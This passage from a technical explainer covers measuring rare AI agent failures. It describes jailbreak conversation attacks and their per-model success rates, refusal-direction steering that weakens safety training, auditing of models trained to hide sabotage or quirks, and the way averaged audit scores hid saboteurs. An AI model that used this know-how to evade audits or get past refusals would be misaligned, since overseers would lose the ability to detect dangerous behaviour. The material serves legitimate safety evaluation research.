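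By contrast, giving the auditor records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark raised scores in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The benchmark's abstract alone produced most of this rise. The target models were the same throughout, so the scores depended heavily on what the auditor knew. Neither resource had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours, sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions. Slater and colleagues left out resistance to shutdown because it was very rare in their pilot tests, so the experiment offers little guidance on behaviours as rare as a database deletion.

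The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* suggests treating a red team (people or programs that search for failures) as a process that produces inputs with certain probabilities. The process then has a failure rate, even if the team has never found a failure. If the attempts are independent and the process stays the same, 3,000 attempts without a failure show that the next attempt has at most about a one-in-1,000 chance of finding one. This bound applies only to that red team, because users produce different inputs.

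### Bounds over hostile conversations

A bound of this kind is easier to interpret if the tester writes down the distribution of attacks in advance. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) did this for conversations with chat models in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*. Their main tests used 68 harmful requests, 28 on chemical and biological topics and 40 on cybercrime. For each request, three language models wrote less harmful questions on related subjects, and the researchers kept 100. They linked questions that had similar meanings but were not near-duplicates.

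Each test conversation consisted of five different questions, which allows about nine billion possible sequences per request. The researchers sampled from these in four ways:

- Five questions at random, each with a 20% chance of a jailbreak prompt, a text meant to overcome the model's safety training, in front of it.
- A path of linked questions that could end anywhere.
- A path of linked questions that ended close to the harmful request.
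- An adaptive path that tended to move towards the harmful request when the model answered and away from it when the model refused.

The researchers drew 50 conversations for each request and sampling method. They used GPT-4o to judge whether any answer revealed the harmful information, then calculated a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability that one did. The table gives the median lower and upper bounds of these intervals for the cybercrime requests under two of the methods.

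| Model | Random questions with jailbreaks | Adaptive path |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |

Random questions with jailbreaks were the most effective attack on DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large, but the least effective on Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b. A tester therefore can't treat any one of these distributions as the worst case for every model.

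The intervals are also wide. Nova Premier's is what 50 conversations without a failure give, and the one-sided bound would be 5.8%.

The bounds apply to conversations drawn from these question sets in these proportions, as GPT-4o judged them. They don't cover longer conversations or attackers who write their own questions in response to the model's answers. In tests on one request, added length generally raised the bounds for Llama, DeepSeek and Claude. The sampling probabilities did not come from records of real attacks. The models had no tools, so the results don't cover actions such as deleting a database.

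*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) bounds the probability of staying safe along the worst path through a conversation, rather than the average over paths. The method groups parts of conversations into modes, takes the lowest probability of staying safe within each mode and during each move between modes, and combines these probabilities along the least safe path. If the bound is correct, it covers any mix of the modelled paths, including the mix that ordinary users produce. For conversations the method covers, testers would then not need to assume that stress is worse than ordinary use.

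Such bounds weaken as conversations get longer. If the tester knows only that each turn is safe with probability at least 99.9%, whatever came before, the guarantee for 20 turns is 0.999^20, or about 98%. The combined method is meant to give a stronger guarantee than this multiplication.

### Planting failures to measure a search

A search that finds no failures is stronger evidence if the same search reliably finds known failures. Testers can measure this by training a hidden behaviour into a model and giving the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is. The share of auditors who identify it is the search's power. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) reports that three of four teams found the hidden objective. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an automated agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. If these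 were random samples, the 95% lower bounds on power would be only 25% and 39%.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. The investigator could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

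With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding summaries of Petri audits lowered the success rate to 30.9%, partly because the investigator spent time on false leads from the summaries. These audits used Petri's default scenarios, which mostly offered the model opportunities for serious sabotage. The best tool used another model to write many passages for the target to continue, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. On the hardest group of models, the success rate averaged 22.2% across tools.

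The averages combine behaviours with very different detection rates. With chat alone, the investigator identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. One version's hidden behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, appeared only when a user discussed specific legislation. The investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 15 of 16 with the best tools. Another behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found it through chat, but with a tool that made the model write the user's messages, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

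These differences also limit the value of repeating a clean audit, because a second run is likely to miss many of the same behaviours as the first. Two runs would together miss only 18% of behaviours if each run independently had a 58% chance of finding any given behaviour.

Testing an auditor's power to detect planted behaviours also requires models with nothing planted in them. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor read 50 answers from a Llama 70B model that had not been trained to have a hidden quirk. Under two prompts, the auditor correctly concluded that the model had no quirk in only 49% to 53% of attempts. Under a third prompt, which forbade the model from denying that it had goals, the auditor was correct in 8% of attempts. An auditor that reports a problem in almost every model will find many planted behaviours, but its reports are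 weak evidence that a particular model has one.

The most relevant exercise for coding agents is *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), which used Anthropic's pre-release audit. The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless models as controls. The auditing tool Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts per model from about 700 seed instructions. A human auditor using these results classified all five models correctly within two hours, but the automated reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

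The judge usually flagged sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but the evidence disappeared when the system averaged thousands of scores, because even the control models misbehaved in various ways. Testers looking for a rare catastrophic action therefore need to read the worst transcripts as well as the averages.

The saboteurs made no special effort to hide, and catching three out of three gives a lower bound of only 37% on detection power. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could spot models that deliberately underperform. It used ten models and one team of auditors, which the paper says was too small a sample to estimate detection rates.

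To measure the power of its stress test, the company could train copies of the coding agent that delete a database in the sandbox, each in response to a different trigger. As with staged failures for a grader, if the test found the triggers in all 59 of 59 copies, that would show its power for that kind of trigger is at least 95%. This holds only if the 59 triggers are a random sample of those that could arise by accident, and nobody has a list to sample from. Engineers who build a stress test around passwords and deadlines may also plant similar triggers. Planting triggers doesn't help with an agent that has the same tiny risk in every situation, because it has no trigger to find.

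### Evidence beside a rate

Stress tests can find failures that a direct test of practical size would almost certainly miss. Engineers can then repair the failure, or testers can measure its elicitation probability and check the company's records for how common the situation is. Treutlein and colleagues found overt sabotage even in models that did it in less than 1% of ordinary coding sessions. They consider audit scores useful for comparing models under the same tests but not meaningful as absolute numbers, because the mix of prompts is arbitrary and adversarial.

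A stress test can also be more relevant than an average failure rate if some users are hostile. An attacker who finds a situation where the agent usually fails can repeat it as often as the company allows, so the situation's rarity in past traffic offers little protection. A stress test that finds no failures is still limited by the effort put into it. The Alignment Research Center points out that users may search with more resources than the red team had, or stumble on inputs the team never considered.

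A stress test that finds no failures may not justify an estimate of the failure rate, because the situations testers choose may not represent deployment and the search may miss failures. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of large changes in deployment barely better than chance. An agent that recognises a test may also avoid failing in it.

The number of ordinary test runs a company needs can depend heavily on the audit's assumed power, which is its chance of detecting a dangerous hidden behaviour if the agent has one. Suppose the company is initially 90% confident that its agent's failure rate is at most one in 100 million, and the remaining 10% is the chance that the agent has such a behaviour. If the audit has a power of 58% and never raises false alarms, a clean result lowers the 10% to 4.5%. Under the conservative Bayesian method, the company could then claim 95% confidence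 in a rate below one in a million without any ordinary test runs. With a power of 22%, the chance falls only to 8.0%, and the company needs about 500,000 clean runs to make the same claim. Both power figures come from *AuditBench*, where none of the planted behaviours was deleting a database.

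## Importance sampling over the model's outputs

A stress test may reveal a situation in which the coding agent could delete the database, but the company still has to measure how often it would do so there. If the elicitation probability is one in a million, a tester who repeats the situation will see one deletion per million runs on average. Importance sampling over outputs is faster. The tester alters the model so that it deletes databases far more often, then corrects each result for the change in its probability. The situation stays fixed, unlike in the reweighting of inputs described earlier.

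### The estimator for one prompt

Take a single prompt and let y be a complete output, which for an agent is its whole chain of actions. The original model produces y with probability p(y). The altered model, known as the proposal, produces it with probability q(y). Let Φ(y) be 1 if y is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The prompt's elicitation probability, written μ here, is:

μ = Σ p(y) · Φ(y), summed over all possible outputs

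The tester draws N outputs from the proposal, keeps the failures, gives each one its importance weight p(y)/q(y), and divides the total by N:

μ̂ = (1/N) · Σ Φ(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many tests is μ. Each draw produces output y with probability q(y), so its average contribution is:

Σ q(y) · Φ(y) · p(y)/q(y) = Σ p(y) · Φ(y) = μ

The cancellation works only where q(y) is above zero. If the original model can fail in a way that the proposal cannot, the estimate leaves that failure out.

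Language models suit this method because the tester can calculate both probabilities. The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so the tester can run a finished output through both models and divide one probability by the other.

Suppose the original agent deletes the database once in a million runs, and the proposal makes every way of deleting it 100,000 times as likely. The proposal then deletes it in 10% of runs, and each deletion has a weight of 1/100,000. A test of 1,000 runs will contain about 100 deletions, which gives an estimate of (100 × 1/100,000)/1,000, or one in a million.

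As with inputs, the ideal proposal would produce nothing but failures, in their original proportions:

q*(y) = p(y) · Φ(y)/μ

Every output would then have a weight of exactly μ, but nobody can build this proposal directly because its formula contains the unknown μ. The formula does show that a good proposal has to fail often and in the same ways as the original.

### What determines the error

Yang and colleagues divide the variance of the estimate along these lines:

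Var(μ̂) = (μ²/N) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Here r is the failure rate under the proposal, and χ² measures the mismatch between the two models' failures. If a(y) is the share of the original model's failures that take the form y, and b(y) is the same share for the proposal, then:

χ² = Σ a(y)²/b(y) − 1

The mismatch is zero when the shares agree and becomes very large when the proposal rarely produces a kind of failure common in the original.

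The variance formula follows from writing p(y) = μ · a(y) and q(y) = r · b(y) for each failure y. The weight is then (μ/r) · a(y)/b(y), and the average squared result of one run is μ²(1 + χ²)/r. Subtracting the square of the average result, μ², gives the variance.

For μ = one in a million, r = 0.1, χ² = 4 and N = 1,000, the standard error as a share of μ is √((9 + 40)/1,000), or about 22%. Direct sampling, the special case where r = μ and χ² = 0, needs about 20 million runs for the same precision. At $6.86 a run, direct sampling would cost about $140 million, while importance sampling would cost $6,860 plus the cost of building the proposal.

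| Failure rate under the proposal | Mismatch (χ²) | Relative error after 1,000 runs | Direct runs for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 31% | 10 million |
| 10% | 0 | 9.5% | 111 million |
| 10% | 4 | 22% | 20 million |
| 10% | 1,000 | 316% | 100,000 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 105% | 900,000 |

A proposal distribution that produces failures in 90% of runs can be much worse than one that produces them in 1%, if it rarely samples the failures that are most likely under the original model.

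### Weights in long episodes

An output's weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the models compound. Suppose a failure is 2,000 tokens long, and the original model gives each token a probability 1% higher than the proposal does. Its weight is 1.01^2,000, or about 440 million. The proposal will almost never produce this failure, and a single appearance would outweigh every other result in the test.

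Differences that all point the same way are the worst case. If the ratios among failures instead vary independently around 1 with standard deviation σ, the mismatch over T tokens is:

χ² = (1 + σ²)^T − 1

| Typical variation per token (σ) | Mismatch after 2,000 tokens | After 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.22 | 6.4 |
| 5% | 147 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 10% | 4.4 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁸⁶ |

An agent that writes 200 tokens at each of 100 steps produces 20,000 tokens. A proposal that typically differs from the original by 5% per token would be useless for this agent.

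The usual symptom is weight collapse, in which one or two outputs carry nearly all the weight. Testers measure it with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². If 99 failures have equal weights and one has a weight a thousand times larger, the effective sample size is 1.2, so the 100 failures provide little more information than one would.

Only tokens that the model generates add ratios to the product. A long prompt adds none, because both models receive it unchanged. Any stretch of output in which the tester uses the original model also leaves the product unchanged, because every ratio there is exactly 1.

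### Failures the proposal misses

Weight collapse at least leaves a visible sign if the heavy output appears in the test. The estimate is more misleading when it doesn't.

Suppose the coding agent can delete the database in two ways. In one run in ten million it types the wrong database name, and in nine runs in ten million it executes an old cleanup script that drops every table. The elicitation probability is therefore one in a million. The tester builds a proposal under which the agent types the wrong name in 10% of runs but executes the script in only one run in 100,000.

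A test of 1,000 runs then has a 99% chance of containing no script failures. In that case, the tester sees about 100 deletions, all with the same weight, and estimates the rate at one in ten million, which is ten times too low. The standard error calculated from these results is only 9.5% of the estimate, but the true relative error, from the variance formula, is about 900%. In the remaining 1% of tests, a script failure appears with a weight of 0.09 and raises the estimate to about 90 times the true rate. The estimates average out to the true rate of one in a million, so the method is unbiased even though almost every test gives an answer far too low.

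The effective sample size does not reveal the problem either, because all the observed weights are equal. Yang and colleagues note that in their own method, unseen kinds of failure can make the mismatch arbitrarily large while the measured effective sample size remains high.

### When an estimate gives a bound

An upper confidence bound has to hold even if the proposal misses the main route to failure, so the tester must know an upper limit on the weights. If no possible failure has a weight above W, then μ is at most W · r, and the tester can bound r with the exact binomial method. In the example where every deletion had a weight of 1/100,000, 100 deletions in 1,000 runs give an upper bound of 11.7% on r and therefore 1.17 in a million on μ.

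After N runs without a failure, the bound is:

μ ≤ 3W/N

For 1,000 clean runs to show that the failure rate is at most one in a million, W must be at most 1/3,000. The tester therefore has to know that the proposal makes every possible failure at least 3,000 times as likely as it was under the original model. The tester can easily compute the weight of any output they have seen, but the largest weight among all failures is hard to compute because there are too many outputs to check. Yang and colleagues calculate that GPT-2 Small, whose vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, can write about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of ten tokens.

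Defensive sampling limits the weights, but not tightly enough to help. If a tenth of the runs use the original model, showing that μ is below one in a million takes 30 million clean runs, ten times as many as direct sampling needs.

A lower bound needs no limit on the weights. The estimate is never negative and its average is μ, so it can reach 20 times μ in at most 5% of tests. If it did so more often, its average would exceed μ. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a 95% lower confidence bound, provided the tester fixed the proposal before drawing the final sample. For example, if the estimate is one in 10,000, the elicitation probability is at least one in 200,000 with 95% confidence. For an agent that will meet only this situation, that result rules out a claimed limit of one in a million at the same confidence level. An estimate of one in a billion would not confirm the limit,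 because the proposal may have missed a route to the catastrophic action.

### Wu and Hilton's first experiments

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) began this line of research with a much simpler problem than agent failures, which was to estimate how often a model would output a particular token next. The study tested three small models, with one, two and four layers, on random strings from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or English words. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the only randomness came from the inputs.

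The researchers ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and distribution to obtain reference rates. They then selected 256 tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each estimation method 65,536 model calls, few enough that direct sampling would almost always have returned zero.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. The simpler one made helpful tokens more likely at each position of the input separately. The other took a random walk through complete inputs, replacing one token at a time, which let it find tokens that help only in combination. The random walk did better on the larger models, and the simpler method did better on the smaller ones.

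The other two methods extrapolated from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The better one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,536 recorded activations it can create about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare token even if no recorded activation did.

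Both importance sampling methods were more accurate than both extrapolation methods. The Alignment Research Center, where the work took place, had hoped for the opposite, because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the failure. Wu and Hilton give an extreme example of this weakness, a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. The hash is a scrambled code that nobody can reverse, so no search will find an input with a chosen hash, but anyone can estimate how often that hash occurs by treating hashes as random.

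Failed searches were also a problem, and many estimates were zero. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the reference rates. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that a tester could not make this adjustment for a real system, since the rates are unknown. Their scoring rule accepts zeros and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. When the penalty for underestimates is much heavier, Quadratic Logit Decomposition can outrank a less biased method because it tends to overestimate. A company trying to show that its agent is safe should use this kind of scoring rule, because an underestimate could lead it to release a dangerous agent.

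### Steering a model towards harmful answers

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the outputs themselves. They used the 313 harmful requests from their repeated-sampling experiment and five open models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Olmo-3-7B and Phi-4. Their method has four steps:

1. **Find the refusal direction.** The researchers record a model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in the activations that is associated with refusing.
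2. **Weaken it.** Removing part of this direction while the model writes makes harmful answers more common. The technique is a form of activation steering.
3. **Stay close to the original.** The proposal can mix the steered model's token probabilities with the original model's, or use the steered model for only the first few tokens and the original for the rest.
4. **Choose the settings.** The researchers generate trial answers to 10% of the requests under random settings. They then pick the settings under which the harmful answers are most probable, after weighting each answer by its importance.

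Mixing the probabilities at every token keeps the weights finite but does not limit them enough for a useful bound. With an equal mixture, the ratio at each token is at most 2, so the limit on the weight over 100 tokens is 2^100, or about 10³⁰. Switching back to the original model after a few tokens limits the weight more effectively, because each later token has a ratio of 1.

The researchers drew 1,000 answers per request from the chosen proposal and compared the resulting estimates with direct estimates from 10,000 answers. A fine-tuned judge model classified answers as harmful or not. Importance sampling matched the direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 were enough for rates near one in 10,000. With 500 samples, it also found more requests with a non-zero risk than direct sampling did with 1,000.

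The method also worked on milder failures. Angell and colleagues asked two of the models 20 leading but harmless questions to test for sycophancy, and another 20 to test for invented facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

The comparison is weak at the lowest rates. When the rate is one in 10,000, a set of 10,000 direct samples contains only one failure on average, and about 37% of the time it contains none. The researchers excluded requests with no failures in the direct sample, so the comparison did not test the smallest estimates. One of these was a 5-in-a-trillion chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to a particular request. Checking that figure by direct sampling would take about 600 billion answers.

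Even an accurate estimate applies only to the exact wording of the request. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but for one paraphrase it was 19%. The researchers then checked the most dangerous paraphrases by direct sampling, with 100 answers to each:

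| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | With the most dangerous paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |

The estimates had therefore correctly identified more dangerous wordings. In a further test, risk estimates for 30% of the paraphrases accurately predicted the worst risk among the other 70%.

Judge errors affect importance sampling as much as direct sampling. A person can review the flagged answers, but has to check those with large weights most carefully, since a mistake in one of them can change the result.

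### Iterative Unalignment

Angell and colleagues need harmful answers to choose the settings of their proposal, but a tester may have no examples of an action that occurs once in a billion runs. Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, can start without any. It trains a copy of the model to fail, with a penalty that keeps the copy close to the original.

Training uses a search signal, a score that rises as failure becomes more likely and can be calculated even for outputs that contain no failure. If the failure is the appearance of a certain word, the signal is that word's log-probability averaged over all positions. The signal does not have to match the failure exactly. If failure requires an agent to gain extra permissions and then issue a delete command, Yang and colleagues suggest that a signal for the command alone might be enough. The proposal would then produce many delete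 commands without the necessary permissions, which the grader would count as harmless. A signal that misses some routes to failure is much worse, because nothing else in the training leads the model towards them.

The penalty, or regulariser, compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, at each position of each output. It uses the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ q(u) · log(q(u)/p(u)), summed over the vocabulary

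Yang and colleagues penalise the reverse divergence rather than the mismatch χ², even though χ² appears in the variance formula. The largest contributions to χ² come from failures that the proposal hardly ever produces, so most training batches would not contain them. The reverse divergence is easier to measure because it depends mainly on outputs the proposal produces often. The penalty helps keep the proposal from concentrating on a few failures, but it cannot restore a route that the search signal misses.

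Training increases the penalty when the observed weights become too uneven and relaxes it when they are even enough. Weak fixed penalties let the proposal settle on a few outputs and gave estimates that were far too low, while strong ones kept failures too rare to count. After 300 rounds of 128 outputs each, the researchers froze the proposal and drew new outputs for the estimate. On one A100 graphics processor, training took under four minutes for 10-token outputs from GPT-2 Small and about 18 minutes for 50-token outputs.

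### How the method performed

The tests used GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. There were 319 events, and most had nothing to do with safety:

- 246 events in which a particular token appeared somewhere in an output of 10, 30 or 50 tokens.
- 63 events in which a simple classifier's profanity score for the text exceeded a threshold.
- 10 events in which three particular words all appeared, in a fixed order or in any order.

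The researchers chose artificial events so that they could check their answers with a shortcut that doesn't exist for a database deletion. At every position, the model assigns a probability to the target token, even if it then writes a different one. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the event's rate from every ordinary output. About a million outputs were enough to measure a rate of 1.1 in a billion with a standard error of 1.3%. Counting appearances would have taken about 100 billion outputs to get the error down to 10%.

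Yang and colleagues measured accuracy as the error, in orders of magnitude, that 95% of repeated estimates stay within. Estimates that are too low can score well on the more familiar mean squared error, because an estimate of zero has a relative squared error of only 1. In one of their tests, the estimates were worst for the rarest token, which had a probability of about one in ten billion, and most were far below the true rate. But measured by mean squared error, that token showed the greatest improvement over direct sampling.

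The table gives the average number of outputs needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true rate. It covers single tokens with rates between one in 100 million and one in 10 million.

| Model and output length | Iterative Unalignment | Direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 349 | 87 million |
| GPT-2 Small, 30 tokens | 255 | 77 million |
| GPT-2 Small, 50 tokens | 1,103 | 92 million |
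| Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 1,445 | 135 million |

These figures exclude training. With training included, the average saving in computing time for GPT-2 Small was 1,750-fold at 10 tokens, 1,660-fold at 30 and 949-fold at 50. The saving stayed above 800-fold at every level of accuracy the researchers plotted.

The figures for direct sampling are the rule of three in another form. A test with no failures gives an estimate of zero, which counts as an infinite error, so at least 95% of tests must contain a failure. That takes about 3/μ outputs per test, the same number that would establish an upper bound of μ on the failure rate if none failed. Direct sampling supports that bound without any assumption about the routes to failure, but a few hundred outputs from a trained proposal do not support it without such an assumption.

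With 128 outputs per estimate, the average 95th-percentile error for GPT-2 Small was about 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16, for tokens rarer than one in 10 million. An error of that size could turn a true rate of one in a million into an estimate of one in 16 million. The 1.2 figure is an average over events, so some had larger errors. A tester who adds a 16-fold safety margin also assumes that the method works as well on the new failure as it did on these tokens.

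Events that required several words were harder. The next table uses the same factor-of-ten standard for 10-token outputs from GPT-2 Small.

| Event | Rate | Saving in outputs | Saving in computing time, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and", in order | 1 in 390 | 12-fold | none (59 times the cost) |
| "the", "was", "village", in order | 1 in 174,000 | 1,020-fold | 7.6-fold |
| "the", "was", "connect", in order | 1 in 800,000 | 2,090-fold | 35-fold |
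| "the", "was", "connect", in any order | 1 in 269,000 | 196-fold | 11-fold |

The savings were smaller partly because these events were more common than the rarest single tokens, so direct sampling needed fewer samples. The last event was also harder to cover because its three words can appear in six orders, and a good proposal has to produce all six in the right proportions. A database deletion that depends on finding a credential, choosing the wrong server and ignoring a warning may be more like these events than like a single token.

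Yang and colleagues also tested what happens when the search signal doesn't match the event. They trained a proposal to write the word "connect", then used it for events that required other words as well or accepted alternatives to "connect". Errors grew as the events matched the signal less closely. The experiment was small, but a tester looking for a real failure will usually have an imperfect signal too.

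Iterative Unalignment did much better than the method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), which repeatedly edits a finished output and accepts or rejects each edit. Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on five single tokens. The editing method gave reasonable estimates for the two most common tokens, which had rates of about one in 1,600 and one in 87,000, but it never produced the other three, which had rates between one in 560,000 and one in 69 million. Iterative Unalignment estimated all five rates to within a factor of 1.6 and used less computing time. The researchers did not tune the editing method for each event, so this may not have been its best performance.

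### From short texts to agents

Angell and colleagues studied single answers from models without extended reasoning, and Yang and colleagues studied outputs of at most 50 tokens. Neither group tested a multi-step agent. Yang and colleagues used database deletion as a motivating example but did not run an experiment on it.

On paper, the extension is simple. An episode alternates between the model's actions and the tools' responses. If both models work in the same environment, a tool is equally likely to give a particular response after the same history, so its probability cancels out of the weight:

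weight = Π p(aₜ | history)/q(aₜ | history)

Here aₜ is everything the model writes at step t, including any hidden reasoning. Angell and colleagues give a similar formula for conversations with a simulated user but leave that case to future work.

Length is the main difficulty, since an agent may write thousands of times as many tokens as the outputs in these tests contain. A tester could alter the model at only one step, such as when the coding agent discovers that its password has expired, and use the original model everywhere else. The weight would then depend on a few hundred tokens instead of 20,000. But this helps only with failures that begin at the chosen step. If the agent usually goes wrong earlier, the proposal will miss most failures and the estimate will be too low.

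Training a proposal also costs more for an agent. At $6.86 an episode, the 38,400 outputs that Yang and colleagues used for training would cost about $263,000 for a single situation, before the cost of updating the model. Both methods need access to the model's weights, so an outside tester with only API access could not use either. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a proposal by sampling only from the original model and spending more of the budget on unfinished outputs that seem likely to fail. It still uses the model's internal activations to choose those outputs.

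The larger limitation is that altering the model does not make dangerous situations more common. The three agents in the first section all had a failure rate of one in a million, but for different reasons. Suppose a tester draws situations at random from deployment and uses a proposal that raises any elicitation probability below 50% to 50%. Agent A, which is equally risky everywhere, then fails once every two runs on average. Agent B fails once every 2,000 runs, because its dangerous situation makes up only one in 1,000 episodes. Agent C still fails once in a million runs, because it already fails every time it meets its dangerous situation.

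## Reaching rare failures in stages

A tester can reach rare failures without altering the model if the failures develop step by step. Before the coding agent deletes the database, it may have to find a stronger credential, connect to the wrong server and write a destructive command. Each step may be common enough to measure even if the whole sequence is extremely rare. The tester runs the agent until some episodes complete the first step, saves them at that point, and starts new runs from the saved copies to see how many complete the second. The failure rate is the product of these shares:

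p = P(stage 1) · P(stage 2 | stage 1) · … · P(failure | last stage)

Here P(stage 2 | stage 1) is the probability that an episode that reaches stage 1 goes on to reach stage 2. The method is called multilevel splitting because it splits each run that reaches an intermediate stage into several continuations. Subset simulation uses the same product but creates new samples by slightly changing the ones that got furthest.

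### Six stages at one in ten

Suppose a password expires during a task, and one run in ten gets from each stage to the next.

| Stage | What the agent has done | Share of runs that get this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked for another credential outside the project | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | Opened a file containing an administrator's password | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | Logged in with that password | 1 in 1,000 |
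| 4 | Connected to the production server instead of the test copy | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | Written a command that drops every table | 1 in 100,000 |
| 6 | Confirmed the command after a warning | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The tester starts 1,000 ordinary runs, and about 100 reach stage 1. The tester restarts each of those runs ten times, which gives 1,000 runs for the next stage, and repeats this until about 100 of the last 1,000 runs delete the database.

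If the runs within a stage are independent, the relative variance of each stage's estimate is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. The variances of the six stages sum to about 0.054, and the square root of that is a relative error of 23%. The staged test uses 6,000 runs, while direct sampling needs about 18 million for the same precision. At $6.86 a run, the staged test costs at most $41,000 and direct sampling costs more than $120 million.

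The advantage grows as failures become rarer. For a rate of one in a billion, nine stages of 1,500 runs each give the same 23% error. That is 13,500 runs in total, while direct sampling would need about 18 billion.

In the adaptive version, the tester doesn't have to know the stage probabilities in advance. A score measures how close each run has come to failure, and the tester sets each threshold so that the top 100 of 1,000 runs pass.

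### When restarted runs resemble one another

Ten runs restarted from the same point share the same files, conversation and earlier mistakes, so they tend to end alike. If their intraclass correlation is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. Applying it to the five restarted stages raises the relative error from 23% to 42%. With a correlation of 1, the error is 68%.

The real error can be larger, because similarities also carry over from stage to stage. By stage 6, all the surviving runs may descend from one or two of the original 1,000. Testers can check for this by repeating the whole procedure several times from new starting runs and comparing the estimates.

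Dependence weakens an upper bound even more. Suppose the database server rejects every deletion without an administrator's password, so all deletions must pass through stage 3. The tester restarts 100 saved runs from that stage 30 times each and sees no deletion. If the 3,000 continuations were independent, they would bound the risk after stage 3 at one in 1,000 and the overall failure rate at one in a million. But the risk may be concentrated in a few kinds of saved run. Without an assumption about how concentrated it is, the continuations can't support a tighter bound than 100 clean runs would, about 3%. The overall bound is then one in 33,000 at best, before any allowance for error in the first three stages.

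### Saving and restoring an agent

A staged test needs a score that rises before the failure and an environment that the tester can save and restore. Developers have built such environments for other purposes. *SPROUT* (2026) resumes failed coding runs from any intermediate step by restoring the files and the conversation. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar system for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The system divides each task into milestones, such as updating a record, preparing a report and exporting it as a PDF. It saves the workspace and the agent's context whenever a check confirms that a milestone has been reached.

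Both systems search for successful runs, which developers can use as training data, but neither estimates a probability. To estimate a failure rate, the tester must also count the unsuccessful runs.

The tester has to restore more than the files. *Returning to Development States* (2026) found that a fresh agent in a restored environment lacks the earlier agent's understanding of it. If the coding agent had already decided that the production server was a test copy, a fresh agent might check the server's name again and notice the mistake, which would make the estimated failure rate too low. Online services cause a similar problem if the tester can't return them to their earlier state.

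### Stages built by hand

Some testers build the starting points themselves instead of saving states that the agent reached. Phuong and colleagues (2024) did this in a test of dangerous capabilities. They ran each model ten times from a prepared state at the start of each milestone. On a task with four milestones, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all 40 runs.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) report that forty complete attempts without a success would put an upper bound of 8.8% on the chance of success, with 97.5% confidence. If the tester can multiply the stage probabilities, the same number of runs split over four milestones gives a bound of about one in 16,600.

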